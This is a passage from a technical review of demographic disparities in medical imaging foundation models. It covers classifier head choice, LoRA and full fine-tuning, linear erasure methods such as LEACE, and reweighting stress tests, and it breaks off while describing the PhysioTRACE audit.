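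The researchers grouped images by race, sex and view (frontal or lateral), and measured disparities by comparing each group's AUROC with the overall AUROC for the same finding. No head had consistently smaller gaps than the others, but the linear head had the most extreme ones, particularly by race and view. Attention pooling narrowed the racial gaps for lung lesions but widened them for pneumonia, even though its overall AUROC for pneumonia was 0.064 higher than the linear head's. For pleural effusion and pneumothorax, the gaps were similar with all three heads. Only the gaps by view shrank fairly steadily from the linear head to the MLP to attention pooling.

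These results do not fit the idea that flexible heads generally make disparities worse by treating groups separately. They also give developers no reason to expect a more accurate head to be fairer. Some of the differences between heads may be noise, since Lotfinia and colleagues found that chance alone can produce sizeable AUROC differences between racial groups in MIMIC-CXR. Testing all three heads on the same patients removes part of this noise, but probably not all.

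### Race information and the size of the gaps

The researchers then trained probes to predict race, sex and view from the information available to each head. The probe for the linear head used the same 768 numbers as the head, while the other probe used the output of the MLP's trained hidden layer.

| Attribute | Linear head | MLP | Attention pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race: Asian | 0.876 | 0.771 | 0.943 |
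| Race: Black | 0.893 | 0.809 | 0.946 |
| Race: White | 0.890 | 0.831 | 0.945 |
| Sex | 0.997 | 0.989 | 0.999 |

Training the MLP to classify disease seems to have discarded some of the information about race. Yet the disparities followed similar patterns with the MLP and the linear head, and differed mainly in size.

Attention pooling required a different kind of probe, because it has no single embedding. The weight that a finding's query *q* gives to position *i* in the image is

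*a*ᵢ = exp(*q*·*k*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*q*·*k*ⱼ),

where *k*ᵢ is a transformed version of the features at that position. (This leaves out a scaling factor and the division of the calculation into several parallel parts.) Nearly all of the head's 37.8 million parameters belong to transformations that the eight findings share. Each finding has only 6,145 parameters of its own, for its query and linear classifier.

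To probe for race, the researchers kept the shared transformations fixed and trained new queries and linear classifiers. A race query can therefore give weight to parts of the image that the pneumonia query gives little or none. The probe's AUROC of about 0.94 shows how much information about race the head can extract, but the averaged features that the pneumonia classifier receives may contain less.

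RAD-DINO has 12 layers, and Gupta and colleagues repeated the experiment with four different sets of layers feeding the attention-pooling head.

| Layers used | AUROC for race | AUROC for pneumonia | Among the largest group gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0.864–0.880 | 0.839 | Yes |
| 9, 10, 11, 12 | 0.950–0.954 | 0.852 | No |
| 2, 3, 11, 12 | 0.939–0.945 | 0.842 | No |
| 3, 6, 9, 12 | 0.943–0.946 | 0.855 | Yes |

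Gupta and colleagues single out the early layers as producing the largest disparities, even though these layers encoded race most weakly. In their detailed results, they also name the evenly spaced layers, which encoded race strongly. A developer who chose the layers that encoded race most weakly would therefore have picked one of the two options with the largest disparities.

A possible explanation is that the early layers contain less information about disease. They had the lowest AUROC on six of the eight findings. If the missing information matters more for some groups than others, gaps between groups can appear even if the classifier does not rely on race. The experiment did not test this. For consolidation, the gaps still varied noticeably even though all four sets of layers had overall AUROCs between 0.826 and 0.831.

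The study covers one encoder and one collection of X-rays, and it measures disparities only by AUROC. Groups with similar AUROCs can still have different error rates, so the choice of head could affect missed diagnoses and false alarms in ways these results would not show. The encoder was frozen throughout, so the study does not test the effect of unfreezing it.

### Low-rank adaptation

Developers can change an encoder without retraining all its weights. The best-known method is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which replaces a weight matrix *W* with

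*W*′ = *W* + *BA*,

where *B* and *A* are two narrow matrices. Training changes only *B* and *A*. A 768-by-768 matrix has 589,824 weights, but if *B* has eight columns and *A* has eight rows, together they have only 12,288, about 2% as many. The original weights stay fixed, but the encoder now produces different features, so it is no longer frozen in the sense used here.

*FairMedFM* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2024) compared LoRA with training only a linear head, as part of a benchmark of 20 foundation models and 17 medical image datasets. The table shows averages, in percentage points, over chest X-rays, skin lesions and eye images.

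| Measure | Frozen encoder, linear head | LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC, all patients | 76.07 | 82.52 |
| AUROC, women | 75.51 | 83.25 |
| AUROC, men | 76.04 | 81.30 |
| AUROC gap between the sexes | 0.53 | 1.95 |
| Equalised-odds score (higher is more equal) | 96.08 | 96.18 |
| Gap in calibration error | 0.75 | 0.35 |

Compared with the frozen encoder, LoRA raised AUROC by 7.7 points for women and 5.3 for men. Women went from slightly behind men to slightly ahead, and the gap became almost four times as large. Error rates at the chosen threshold were about equally balanced between the sexes with both methods, and calibration was more similar between the sexes with LoRA. A hospital that chose the frozen encoder for its smaller AUROC gap would give both men and women a less accurate classifier.

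The averages may also hide larger disparities. Each published gap matches, to within rounding, the difference between women's and men's average AUROCs, so an advantage for women in one collection could cancel an advantage for men in another. Elsewhere in the benchmark, Jin and colleagues found that, across various encoders, classifiers did better for women on MIMIC-CXR and for men on the eye images used here. In their broader comparison, the AUROC gap averaged more than 5 points over all methods.

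That consistency also suggests that the patients, images and labels in a collection affect the direction of a disparity more than the choice of encoder does. If so, unfreezing an encoder would not necessarily remove the disparity, because fine-tuning uses the same data.

*Fair Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), a review, called the evidence on how LoRA affects fairness inconclusive. A later experiment, *Fairness-Aware Fine-Tuning of Vision-Language Models for Medical Glaucoma Diagnosis* (2025), reports an accuracy gap between ethnic groups of 3.95 points without fine-tuning, 3.80 points with ordinary LoRA and 1.17 points with a version of LoRA designed to equalise the groups. These results do little to settle the question because the classifiers were barely better than guessing, which makes the gaps between groups mean little. The system without fine-tuning had a head with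 random weights and was right 50.15% of the time, and LoRA raised accuracy only to between 53% and 54%.

### Frozen and fully fine-tuned X-ray encoders

*Fairness Analysis of CLIP-Based Foundation Models for X-Ray Image Classification* (Sun, Zou and colleagues, 2025) measured disparities before and after full fine-tuning. The study used 1,200 X-rays selected from the NIH collection, about 200 for each of six diseases, with nearly equal numbers of younger and older men and women. All the encoders tested had been trained on images paired with text.

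After fine-tuning, disparities by age and sex were generally smaller for the encoder GLoRIA and larger for the others. The vision-transformer version of MedCLIP had the largest disparities but was also the most accurate system. Its F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of flagged cases that are correct, was 71.1% for younger men and 52.0% for younger women. GLoRIA's F1 scores for the four groups ranged from 47.1% to 50.9%, so even for younger women, MedCLIP scored higher than GLoRIA did for any group.

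*FairLLaVA* (2026) likewise warns that a model that writes chest X-ray reports poorly for every group can look fair if researchers report only the gaps between groups. Publishing each group's performance alongside the gap avoids this.

However, the study by Sun and colleagues is weak evidence about freezing. Before fine-tuning, the systems classified images by comparing them with text prompts, without a trained head. The change in disparities could therefore come from training on labelled images rather than from unfreezing the encoder. The test set was also small, with one fifth of the images, or about 60 for each combination of age and sex. For a group that size, a measured accuracy of 60% has a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

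Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025) came closer to the ideal comparison in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*. They trained the same kind of linear head on eight encoders, first with the encoder frozen and then while updating all its weights. One task was to detect pneumothorax, which doctors often treat by inserting a tube to drain the air from the chest. A tube was visible in 74% of the images with pneumothorax and 11% of those without it. This association, which arose from ordinary medical care, has a Cramér's *V* of 0.63, slightly above the 0.6 in the biased set of portraits described earlier.

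Among the smallest cases of pneumothorax, the head on frozen MedImageInsight detected 96.7% of those with a visible tube. When there was no tube, the heads on all eight frozen encoders did no better than guessing. Patients without a tube may need the classifier most, since a visible tube usually means that someone has already treated the pneumothorax.

Full fine-tuning raised sensitivity for the small cases without a tube to 72.0% with MedImageInsight and 58.6% with Ark+, another X-ray encoder. Neither encoder's overall AUROC for pneumothorax changed significantly, and RAD-DINO's rose only from 0.915 to 0.924. A developer who compared only overall AUROC might have concluded that fine-tuning was not worth the effort.

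On another task, outlining the affected area, seven of the eight encoders did significantly better after fine-tuning. This suggests that the frozen features lacked some of the detail needed to detect a small pneumothorax, which fits the case in the theory section where the image contains disease information that the embedding lacks.

The higher sensitivity could come from flagging more images in general, and the published figures for this subgroup do not include false alarms. Only 138 images showed a small pneumothorax without a tube. The encoder's learning rate during fine-tuning was only one thousandth of the head's, so stronger fine-tuning might have helped more or introduced new shortcuts. The subgroup analysis covered only chest tubes, although the researchers knew the sex and race of most patients in a second task, detecting an enlarged heart.

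Among medical encoders, this is the clearest evidence that freezing can preserve a harmful weakness, though the affected group is not a demographic one. If the evidence on sex points either way, it favors freezing. The AUROC gap in Jin and colleagues' averages grew when the encoder was no longer frozen, as did most of the gaps Sun and colleagues measured. Developers with access to the weights can train frozen and unfrozen versions and compare the results for each group. Those who must keep the encoder frozen can still try several heads, but the most accurate one may not have the smallest disparities.

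### Fine-tuning pathology encoders

In pathology, recent work has focused on removing traces of the hospital, stain and scanner from the features. This could indirectly reduce disparities between patients, because a head can use the hospital as a proxy for the patient groups it serves.

*Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* measured the effect on ten encoders with a robustness index. For each image, the index looks at the nearest images in the embedding space and counts two kinds of neighbour: those with the same tissue class from another hospital (SO) and those with a different class from the same hospital (OS). The index is

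RI = SO / (SO + OS),

so it is 1 if tissue always matters more than hospital and 0 if the reverse is true. Fine-tuning raised the average from 0.72 to 0.87, and all ten encoders improved.

The change was especially clear for Phikon-v2, whose average index rose from 0.47 to 0.81. Before fine-tuning, its embeddings of lymph-node images clustered partly by hospital and not at all by whether the tissue contained cancer. Afterwards, they clustered by whether the tissue contained cancer and almost not at all by hospital. None of the five hospitals had supplied images for the fine-tuning.

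*Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) points out that the earlier paper did not describe its training method, so others cannot reproduce it. The 2026 paper introduces SPECTRA, an openly documented alternative that applies LoRA to seven encoders and trains 2.7% to 4.4% as many weights as each encoder contains.

SPECTRA uses slides of 46 types of human tissue, prepared with 13 staining protocols and scanned on seven machines. During training, the encoder receives a small image of one spot in the tissue and has to find the same spot among 900 images, all made with one other combination of stain and scanner. Traces of the stain or scanner can't distinguish between these images, so the encoder has to match the tissue.

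The robustness index rose for every encoder, by 0.048 to 0.366. The balanced accuracy of a nearest-neighbour classifier, averaged over three datasets, changed by no more than 0.005. The encoders therefore became less sensitive to the hospital without losing much of the information needed to tell tissue classes apart.

Neither paper's benchmarks compare groups of patients, and SPECTRA's design gives no reason to expect it to remove demographic information directly. The two matching images come from the same piece of tissue or from neighbouring slices, so they show the same patient. If the patient's sex or ancestry can be detected from the tissue, it can be detected in both images, and the training does not discourage the encoder from keeping that information. A head could still use it after the traces of the hospital are gone.

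Some researchers keep the encoder frozen and remove unwanted information from its output. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Hospital Domain Bias in Pathology Foundation Models*, Zhang placed a small trainable network, called an adapter, after the encoder. Zhang trained a second network to identify the hospital from the adapter's output, and trained the adapter to make this harder. The hospital became much harder to predict, while disease classification stayed as good or improved.

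A knowledge-guided method from Huang and colleagues (*Nature Communications*, 2025) also addresses demographic bias. It limits how much information passes from the features to the classifier, aiming to separate evidence of disease from traces of the site and the patient's demographics. *Robustifying pathology foundation models via fine-tuning* lists it among the methods that leave the encoder frozen, so any improvement in fairness would come from the layers added after the encoder. Such an improvement would show that a team can reduce some disparities without access to the encoder's weights.

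## Experiments that remove demographic information from the features

Researchers can test whether a head relies on a patient's sex by removing information about sex from the embedding and retraining the head. If accuracy falls, the head had been using something correlated with sex. If a gap between men and women narrows, that signal probably contributed to the gap. A probe cannot show either result. However, the standard methods remove only the part of an attribute that a linear model can recover.

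### Subtracting an attribute from the embedding

The simplest method is residualisation. Kim and colleagues fitted a linear regression that predicts each number in the embedding from the attribute. They subtracted the predicted values and trained a new linear head on what was left, with the same settings as the original head. They measured reliance as the drop in AUROC from the original head to the new one.

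For an attribute with two values, the regression simply predicts the average embedding of each group. Residualisation then amounts to

*h̃* = *h* − μ(*g*),

where μ(*g*) is the average embedding of the patient's group. Suppose one of the numbers averages 0.3 in women and −0.1 in men. A woman with a value of 0.5 and a man with a value of 0.1 both end up at 0.2. The two groups now have the same average, while the differences among women and among men stay as they were. For age, the regression fits a straight line, so any curved relationship with age remains in the embedding.

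This method needs to know every patient's attribute, including that of new patients, because it subtracts a different amount for each group.

Weber, Ingrisch and colleagues (2023), in *Post-hoc Orthogonalization for Mitigation of Protected Feature Bias in CXR Embeddings*, applied the same idea to age, sex and race together. With CXR Foundation's embeddings of MIMIC-CXR images, the logit for pleural effusion rose by an average of 0.42 for every ten years of age. It was 0.69 lower for Black patients than for White patients, which halves the odds. Removing the demographic information reduced all such differences to exactly zero.

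That zero is guaranteed mathematically, because the subtraction removes the linear trend from the input and a linear head cannot put it back. The original differences do not establish bias either, because they were measured across all patients rather than among patients with the same diagnosis.

### What LEACE guarantees

Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that linear models cannot predict an attribute better than a constant guess exactly when all groups have the same average embedding. The proof that equal averages are sufficient uses Jensen's inequality. Cross-entropy and similar losses are convex, so a linear model's average loss cannot be lower than it would be if every embedding were replaced with its group's average. If those averages are equal, every patient then has the same embedding, and a constant guess does just as well.

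LEACE, short for least-squares concept erasure, makes the averages equal while changing the embeddings as little as possible in mean squared distance:

*r*(*h*) = *h* − *W*⁺*PW*(*h* − μ).

Here μ is the average embedding of all patients. The matrix *W* rescales the embeddings so that they vary equally in all directions, *P* projects onto the direction in which the rescaled group averages differ, and *W*⁺ reverses the rescaling. With two groups, LEACE removes one direction out of 768.

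LEACE applies the same formula to every patient, so a hospital needs the attribute to fit LEACE but not to apply it to new patients. Unlike residualisation, LEACE also discards differences among women, and among men, along the erased direction. Its guarantee holds exactly only for the data used to fit it, so small differences between the group averages can reappear in new patients.

Giving groups the same average features does not guarantee equal error rates after the classifier is retrained. Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on short biographies, using embeddings from the language model BERT to predict each person's profession. Erasing gender reduced the typical difference in sensitivity between the sexes from 0.198 to 0.084. When they retrained the classifier on the erased embeddings, accuracy rose from 77.3% to 78.1%, but the gap widened to 0.158. The retrained classifier evidently used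 other features that produced some of the same disparity. The medical experiments below also involved retraining the classifier.

### Why a nonlinear probe can still read the attribute

Suppose a feature is 0 for every woman and either −1 or 1, with equal probability, for every man. The average is 0 in both groups, so a linear probe learns nothing from it. But the square of the feature is 0 for women and 1 for men, and an MLP can learn that rule.

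Real embeddings contain a lot of such information. In *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure*, Askari and Golnari used LEACE to erase sex, race and age together from embeddings of CheXpert images. They then trained new probes, with these AUROCs:

| Encoder and attribute | Linear probe, before | Linear probe, after | MLP probe, before | MLP probe, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiomedCLIP, age | 0.746 | 0.442 | 0.820 | 0.561 |
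| BiomedCLIP, race | 0.704 | 0.512 | 0.683 | 0.591 |
| BiomedCLIP, sex | 0.893 | 0.564 | 0.914 | 0.794 |
| RAD-DINO, age | 0.872 | 0.511 | 0.853 | 0.692 |
| RAD-DINO, race | 0.802 | 0.541 | 0.804 | 0.666 |
| RAD-DINO, sex | 0.998 | 0.683 | 0.998 | 0.994 |

On RAD-DINO features, the MLP probe identified a patient's sex almost as well after erasure as before. Even the linear probe stayed above chance, at 0.683, perhaps because the researchers fitted LEACE to individual images but gave the probes each patient's average embedding.

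Kim and colleagues got a similar result with residualisation. Afterwards, an MLP could still predict sex with an AUROC of 0.97 and race with an AUROC of 0.91. Weber and colleagues concluded that their method makes it infeasible to predict protected attributes directly, but they tested only linear models, whose AUROC for sex fell from 0.979 to 0.507.

An MLP head can still use a patient's sex after linear erasure. A linear head is more constrained, but its predictions may still reveal something about the patient's sex. In *Log-linear Guardedness and its Implications*, Ravfogel, Goldberg and Cotterell (2022) showed that this leakage is bounded when the head chooses between two classes, but that linear erasure does not prevent it when the head chooses among several.

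### Which attributes affect the predictions

Kim and colleagues applied residualisation to 230,697 frontal X-rays of 60,518 patients in MIMIC-CXR. They used hospital records to assign 24 attributes: age, sex, race, body-mass index and 20 medical conditions or histories. They removed each attribute from the embeddings of six encoders and retrained linear heads for ten findings, which gave 1,440 comparisons. The table shows some of the averages.

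| Attribute | Probe's AUROC | Strength of association with findings | Drop in AUROC after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart failure | 0.774 | 0.38 | 0.018 |
| Atrial fibrillation | 0.775 | 0.35 | 0.015 |
| Age | (*R*² = 0.555) | 0.23 | 0.012 |
| Acute kidney injury | 0.708 | 0.35 | 0.011 |
| Race (Black or White) | 0.830 | 0.24 | 0.0015 |
| Sex | 0.942 | 0.09 | below 0.001 |

Heart failure was harder to read from the embeddings than sex or race, yet removing it had the largest effect.

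The third column is based on the odds ratio. If *a* images of patients with the attribute show the finding and *b* do not, and *c* images of patients without the attribute show it and *d* do not, then

odds ratio = (*a*/*b*) / (*c*/*d*).

An odds ratio of 1 means the attribute and the finding are unrelated. Kim and colleagues took the absolute value of its logarithm, so doubling and halving the odds count as equally strong associations. The average of 0.38 for heart failure corresponds to odds that differ by a factor of about 1.5.

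This measure explained 50.6% of the variance in the drop in AUROC. Among binary attributes, how well a probe could read the attribute explained only another 0.6 percentage points. This agrees with the earlier theory, in which the best head gives a group marker no weight if the disease is equally common in both groups.

Race and age had similar average associations with the findings, but removing age reduced performance eight times as much as removing race, so the odds ratio does not fully explain the loss. According to Kim and colleagues, the association with race was concentrated in a few findings and came largely from other medical conditions that differ between the groups. If the embedding encodes those conditions directly, the classifier head can predict the findings without information about race.

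The ranking of attributes was almost the same for all six encoders, with rank correlations of at least 0.969. The size of the effect was less predictable. When the researchers used nine findings to predict the drops for the tenth, the result was worse than predicting a constant for four of the ten findings. A developer could use local odds ratios to decide which attributes to examine first, but not to predict how large the drop will be when they are removed.

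Heart failure can cause an enlarged heart and fluid in the lungs, which were two of the ten findings, so removing its signal from an embedding also removes some of the evidence a radiologist would use. A large drop in AUROC is therefore not evidence of a harmful shortcut. Removing heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age together lowered the AUROC by 0.026, much less than the sum of their separate effects, because these attributes share some directions in the embedding.

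The study has other limits. All the main results come from one hospital, where many of the patients were in intensive or emergency care. A patient counted as having a condition if the diagnosis appeared in any admission, even one after the X-ray. Only one of the six encoders had been trained specifically on chest X-rays. The researchers left RAD-DINO and two other chest X-ray encoders out of the main removal analysis because their pretraining data overlapped with the test collection.

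The focus on linear information is less of a problem for the ranking of attributes. The researchers removed five of them with a nonlinear method and compared the effect with that of removing random directions. Heart failure and age again mattered most, and sex and race least.

### The race gap that removal did not narrow

Kim and colleagues also tested whether removing racial information from the features made the classifiers perform more equally across racial groups. They calculated the AUROC for White, Black, Asian and other patients and took the difference between the highest and lowest values. Across nine encoders, this gap averaged 0.069. On the six encoders in the main analysis, removing racial information changed it from 0.071 to 0.070.

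Removing heart failure and atrial fibrillation instead widened the gap to 0.079, and removing race as well made no further difference. The researchers suggest that losing this disease information hurt the classifier more in some groups than in others. When they removed heart failure, atrial fibrillation and age, the gaps by sex and age changed by 0.0003 on average and narrowed in only 58 of 120 comparisons. In a smaller test on a version of CheXpert, the race gap also persisted after they removed race, and accuracy barely fell.

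Much of the race gap may arise because different groups do worst on different findings, rather than because one group does consistently worse. Averaged over findings, the four groups' AUROCs ranged only from 0.752 to 0.767, a difference of 0.015, while the gap within each finding averaged 0.069. Some groups were also small, with the minimum set at 30 images. Chance therefore probably accounts for part of the gap, as it did in Lotfinia and colleagues' audit, and removing race from the embedding cannot correct that part.

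Weber and colleagues had reported more encouragingly that removing age, sex and race brought most groups' AUROCs closer to the overall value. In one comparison for pleural effusion, a group's shortfall shrank from 12.5% to 7.8%. But their MIMIC-CXR test set contained only 257 patients, of whom 45 were Black and seven were Asian. Kim and colleagues' result for race is more reliable, at least for linear heads and AUROC.

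### The underdiagnosis gap that erasure did narrow

Askari and Golnari measured errors at a threshold instead. They sampled 15,000 patients from CheXpert, set aside 3,000 for testing, and trained MLP heads with 512 hidden units before and after erasing sex, race and age together. For each label, they chose the threshold with the highest Youden's J on a separate validation set.

The table shows differences in the underdiagnosis rate, averaged over three runs. The comparison group was the largest age group for the first two rows and White patients for the third.

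| Patients | BiomedCLIP, before | BiomedCLIP, after | RAD-DINO, before | RAD-DINO, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 40 | 0.167 | 0.054 | 0.136 | 0.101 |
| 40 to 60 | 0.086 | 0.035 | 0.069 | 0.051 |
| Black | 0.095 | 0.044 | 0.106 | 0.096 |

For patients under 40, the gap shrank by 0.113 with BiomedCLIP (95% confidence interval 0.073 to 0.153) and by 0.035 with RAD-DINO (0.027 to 0.042). Erasure lowered the average AUROC by about 0.02 and 0.01, respectively. The results for Black patients were inconclusive, because the confidence interval for BiomedCLIP included zero and the gap with RAD-DINO barely changed. Erasure also did not protect privacy, because an attacker could still tell whether a patient's record had been in the head's training data about as well as before.

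These confidence intervals are based on only three runs, and Askari and Golnari describe them as crude. They also fitted LEACE on all the sampled patients, including those in the test set, so the effect on new patients could be smaller. RAD-DINO's pretraining data included CheXpert, so its results are less representative of a hospital whose images were not used in pretraining.

A narrower gap could mean that the head missed less disease in young patients or more in the comparison group, and we can't tell which from the published gaps. One result suggests that erasure put older patients at a disadvantage. With BiomedCLIP, the underdiagnosis rate for patients aged 80 and over was 2.7 points below the comparison group's before erasure and 3.5 points above it afterwards.

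### How both results could be true

The two studies differ more on age than on race. Kim and colleagues found that removing race information left the gap unchanged, while Askari and Golnari's results were inconclusive. In MIMIC-CXR, removing information about age and two heart conditions did not narrow the age gap in AUROC. In CheXpert, however, erasing information about age, sex and race narrowed the age gap in underdiagnosis.

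The choice of measure may explain much of this. Suppose that removing an attribute changes the logit of every patient in group *g* by the same amount, *c*(*g*). If *z* is a patient's original logit, the group's AUROC is afterwards

*P*(*z*(sick) + *c*(*g*) > *z*(healthy) + *c*(*g*)) = *P*(*z*(sick) > *z*(healthy)).

The shift cancels, so the AUROC within the group stays the same. But at a threshold τ, the underdiagnosis rate becomes

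*P*(*z* + *c*(*g*) < τ, among sick patients in group *g*),

which falls when *c*(*g*) is positive and rises when it is negative.

Residualising race subtracts the same vector from every embedding in a racial group. With a fixed linear head, this subtracts the same number from every logit in that group, so any change in the group's AUROC must come from retraining the head. Kim and colleagues' test was therefore unlikely to find a large change in the race gap, even if the original head had shifted one group's scores substantially.

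The AUROC over all patients is more sensitive to such a shift, but not by much. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, split it into a weighted average,

AUROC = Σ ω(*g*, *k*) · AUROC(*g*, *k*),

where AUROC(*g*, *k*) compares sick patients in group *g* with healthy patients in group *k*, and ω(*g*, *k*) is the share of such pairs. A shift between groups affects only the pairs in which *g* and *k* differ. It makes some of these pairs easier to rank and others harder, so the effects partly cancel.

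The total effect can be small, as in this invented example with numbers similar to those in Kim and colleagues' data. A fifth of the patients are Black and the rest are White, and the disease affects 25% of Black patients and 30% of White patients. The embedding contains a marker for race and a disease score. The score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 in healthy patients and 1 in sick ones. The clinic flags anyone whose predicted probability of disease is above 30%.

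| Features | Missed cases, White | Missed cases, Black | AUROC within each group | AUROC, all patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 31% | 40% | 0.760 | 0.7613 |
| Race removed | 33% | 31% | 0.760 | 0.7598 |

Removing race lowers the overall AUROC by 0.0015, the same as the average drop in MIMIC-CXR. AUROC within each group does not change, but the share of sick Black patients whom the head misses falls by 9 percentage points.

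This example does not show that the heads in MIMIC-CXR used race in this way. It assumes that the embedding identifies race perfectly, but a linear probe could not identify race perfectly from the MIMIC-CXR embeddings. Still, a drop as small as 0.0015 does not rule out a meaningful effect on missed cases. Kim and colleagues reported gaps of 0.14 to 0.17 in false-positive rates by age and race on the original embeddings, but they measured only AUROC when they tested removal.

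### When erasure overshoots

In the example, removing race slightly reversed the gap. This happens because linear erasure equalises the average score over all patients, not among patients with the same diagnosis. If a disease is more common in group A, that group should have a higher average. Suppose sick patients score *d* higher than healthy ones in both groups, and the base rates are π(A) and π(B). According to a formula from He and colleagues, the averages can be equal only if patients in group A score differently from patients in group B with the same diagnosis, by

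−(π(A) − π(B)) · *d*.

The minus sign means that erasure lowers scores in the group where the disease is more common. In the example, the difference is −0.05, so White patients have slightly more missed cases.

Base rates can differ much more between age groups than between racial groups. When they do, a head that uses age tends to miss more disease in young patients than in old ones, as in the example in the section on audits. Erasing age would remove that tendency and make the head slightly more likely to miss disease in old patients than in young ones. The gap for patients under 40 would narrow, while people over 80 could go from being advantaged to being disadvantaged, as they did with BiomedCLIP. The predicted probabilities would probably also become less accurate, as in the theory section's example of a deleted group marker, but Askari and Golnari did not measure calibration.

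He and colleagues tested the formula's consequences on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The attribute was the presence of a chest tube, and the diagnosis was pneumothorax. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without a tube.

Using LEACE to erase information about the tube from RAD-DINO embeddings lowered a linear head's AUROC for pneumothorax from 0.907 to 0.731. About 73% of the loss came from pairs in which only one image had a tube. Before erasure, the head detected pneumothorax more easily in images with a tube, and afterwards it did so more easily in images without one. The AUROC fell only to 0.865 when the researchers equalised the average embeddings of tube and no-tube images separately among images with and without pneumothorax, so that the formula no longer forced a shift.

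Residualisation subtracts the overall difference between groups, which can even add information about the attribute. If sick patients in both groups had the same scores before the subtraction, their scores will differ afterwards. In He and colleagues' data, residualisation made it easier for an MLP to tell which images had a tube among those with the same diagnosis.

This supports the mechanism in one case, but it is only indirect evidence about age or race, because a chest tube is a treatment and its link to the diagnosis was unusually strong.

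### What remains untested

The main weakness of this explanation is that the formula applies to linear heads, but Askari and Golnari used MLPs. In the chest-tube experiment, LEACE reduced an MLP's AUROC by only 0.021, compared with 0.176 for the linear head. This suggests that linear erasure should change an MLP's errors less than a linear head's, which makes the large change with BiomedCLIP harder to explain.

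The underdiagnosis gap for patients under 40 shrank by two thirds with BiomedCLIP but by only a quarter with RAD-DINO, possibly because erasure left less age information in BiomedCLIP's embeddings for an MLP head to use. In the first table, an MLP probe could hardly predict age from BiomedCLIP's embeddings after erasure (AUROC 0.561) but still predicted it fairly well from RAD-DINO's (0.692). Two encoders are too few to establish this explanation.

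Other differences between the studies could matter too. Askari and Golnari erased three attributes at once, so they cannot attribute the change to age alone. They also did not erase the same number of random directions as a control, which would show how much any loss of information changes the gaps. The patients came from different hospitals. If a report did not mention a finding, Kim and colleagues left the image out for that finding, whereas Askari and Golnari counted it as healthy. This choice changes the base rates and which patients the head can make errors on.

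Neither study tested the explanation given here. A direct test would remove only age from one set of embeddings, train both linear and MLP heads, and report each age group's AUROC, underdiagnosis rate and average score among sick patients. If the explanation is right, sick young patients' scores should rise relative to sick older patients' scores, and underdiagnosis rates should change accordingly, while AUROC within each group stays about the same. If underdiagnosis changes without this shift in scores, the cause must be something else, such as losing more disease information for one group than for another.

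## Stress tests that change the link between group and diagnosis

Removing an attribute from the embedding changes the head's input, so a drop in performance may only mean that the removal destroyed evidence of disease. A stress test can keep the encoder, head and test records fixed and change only the weight of each record. The tester first weights the records so that group and diagnosis are correlated as they were in training, then so that they are uncorrelated, and then so that the correlation is reversed. A head that uses group as a proxy for diagnosis should perform worse at each step.

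Performance can also fall because the disease is harder to see in the records that the stress test weights more heavily. The tester therefore trains a second head, the control head, on the same embeddings, using training weights that make group and diagnosis unrelated. The original head is called the exposed head. There is evidence that it relies on the link between group and diagnosis only if its performance falls more than the control head's.

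### Reweighting the same patients

Suppose a test set contains 400 men, half of whom have pneumonia, and 600 women, of whom 100 do. The odds of pneumonia are 1 to 1 for men and 1 to 5 for women, so the odds ratio is 5. Each record's weight is

weight = desired share of the cell / actual share of the cell,

where a cell is one of the four combinations of sex and diagnosis.

| Cell | Patients | Weight, unrelated | Weighted count, unrelated | Weight, reversed | Weighted count, reversed |
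|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, pneumonia | 200 | 0.60 | 120 | 0.25 | 50 |
| Men, healthy | 200 | 1.40 | 280 | 1.75 | 350 |
| Women, pneumonia | 100 | 1.80 | 180 | 2.50 | 250 |
| Women, healthy | 500 | 0.84 | 420 | 0.70 | 350 |

All three versions contain 400 men and 300 sick patients, but the odds ratio is 5 in the original, 1 in the unrelated version and 1/5 in the reversed one.

Suppose the embedding holds a marker for sex and the disease score from the theory section, which has a mean of 0 in healthy patients and 2 in sick ones. If the training data have the same composition as the test set, the best exposed head adds log 5, or 1.61, to every man's logit. The control head is trained with the "unrelated" weights, which make the base rate 30% in both sexes, so it gives the marker no weight. The exposed head's AUROC falls from 0.936 on the original data to 0.906 on the unrelated version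 and 0.876 on the reversed one, while the control head's is 0.921 on all three.

Reweighting does not change the error rates within each sex. If the clinic flags patients with a predicted probability above 30%, the exposed head misses 8% of sick men and 27% of sick women in every version, while the control head misses 16% of both. The stress test therefore measures reliance, and finding out how much of a disparity comes from the link also requires comparing the two heads' error rates by group.

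Reliance and disparity are nevertheless related. Makar and D'Amour (2022), in *Fairness and robustness in anti-causal prediction*, prove that if a classifier's scores have the same distribution in both groups among patients with the same diagnosis, its average loss does not depend on how strongly group and diagnosis are linked. Reweighting only replaces sick patients from one group with sick patients from the other, and healthy patients with healthy patients, and within each diagnosis the classifier performs equally well on both groups.

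### The four steps of PhysioTRACE

*PhysioTRACE* (Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues, 2026) developed this idea into an audit for frozen encoders of EEG and ECG signals, which are recordings of electrical activity in the brain and heart. The audit tested reliance on recording devices and settings, not on race or sex.

The first step, Recover, measures how well the embedding *h* encodes the recording condition *u*, but its score does not affect the verdict. A probe predicts *u* from *h*, and the score is the average of log₂(*q*(*u* | *h*)/*q*₀(*u*)), where *q* is the probability the probe gives to the true condition and *q*₀ is that condition's share of the training data.

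The second step, Stress, compares the two heads under the different weightings. If *D* is a head's AUROC with the original link minus its AUROC with the reversed link, the excess vulnerability is

*G* = *D*(exposed head) − *D*(control head).

In the pneumonia example, *G* is 0.060 − 0 = 0.060. If *G* is below a threshold set in advance, or its confidence interval includes zero, the audit ends with the verdict "no reliance".

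Otherwise, the third step, Intervene, uses the training data to find the directions in the embedding that encode the recording condition and removes them from the test embeddings. Both heads stay fixed, whereas in the previous section's experiments the head was retrained after the removal.

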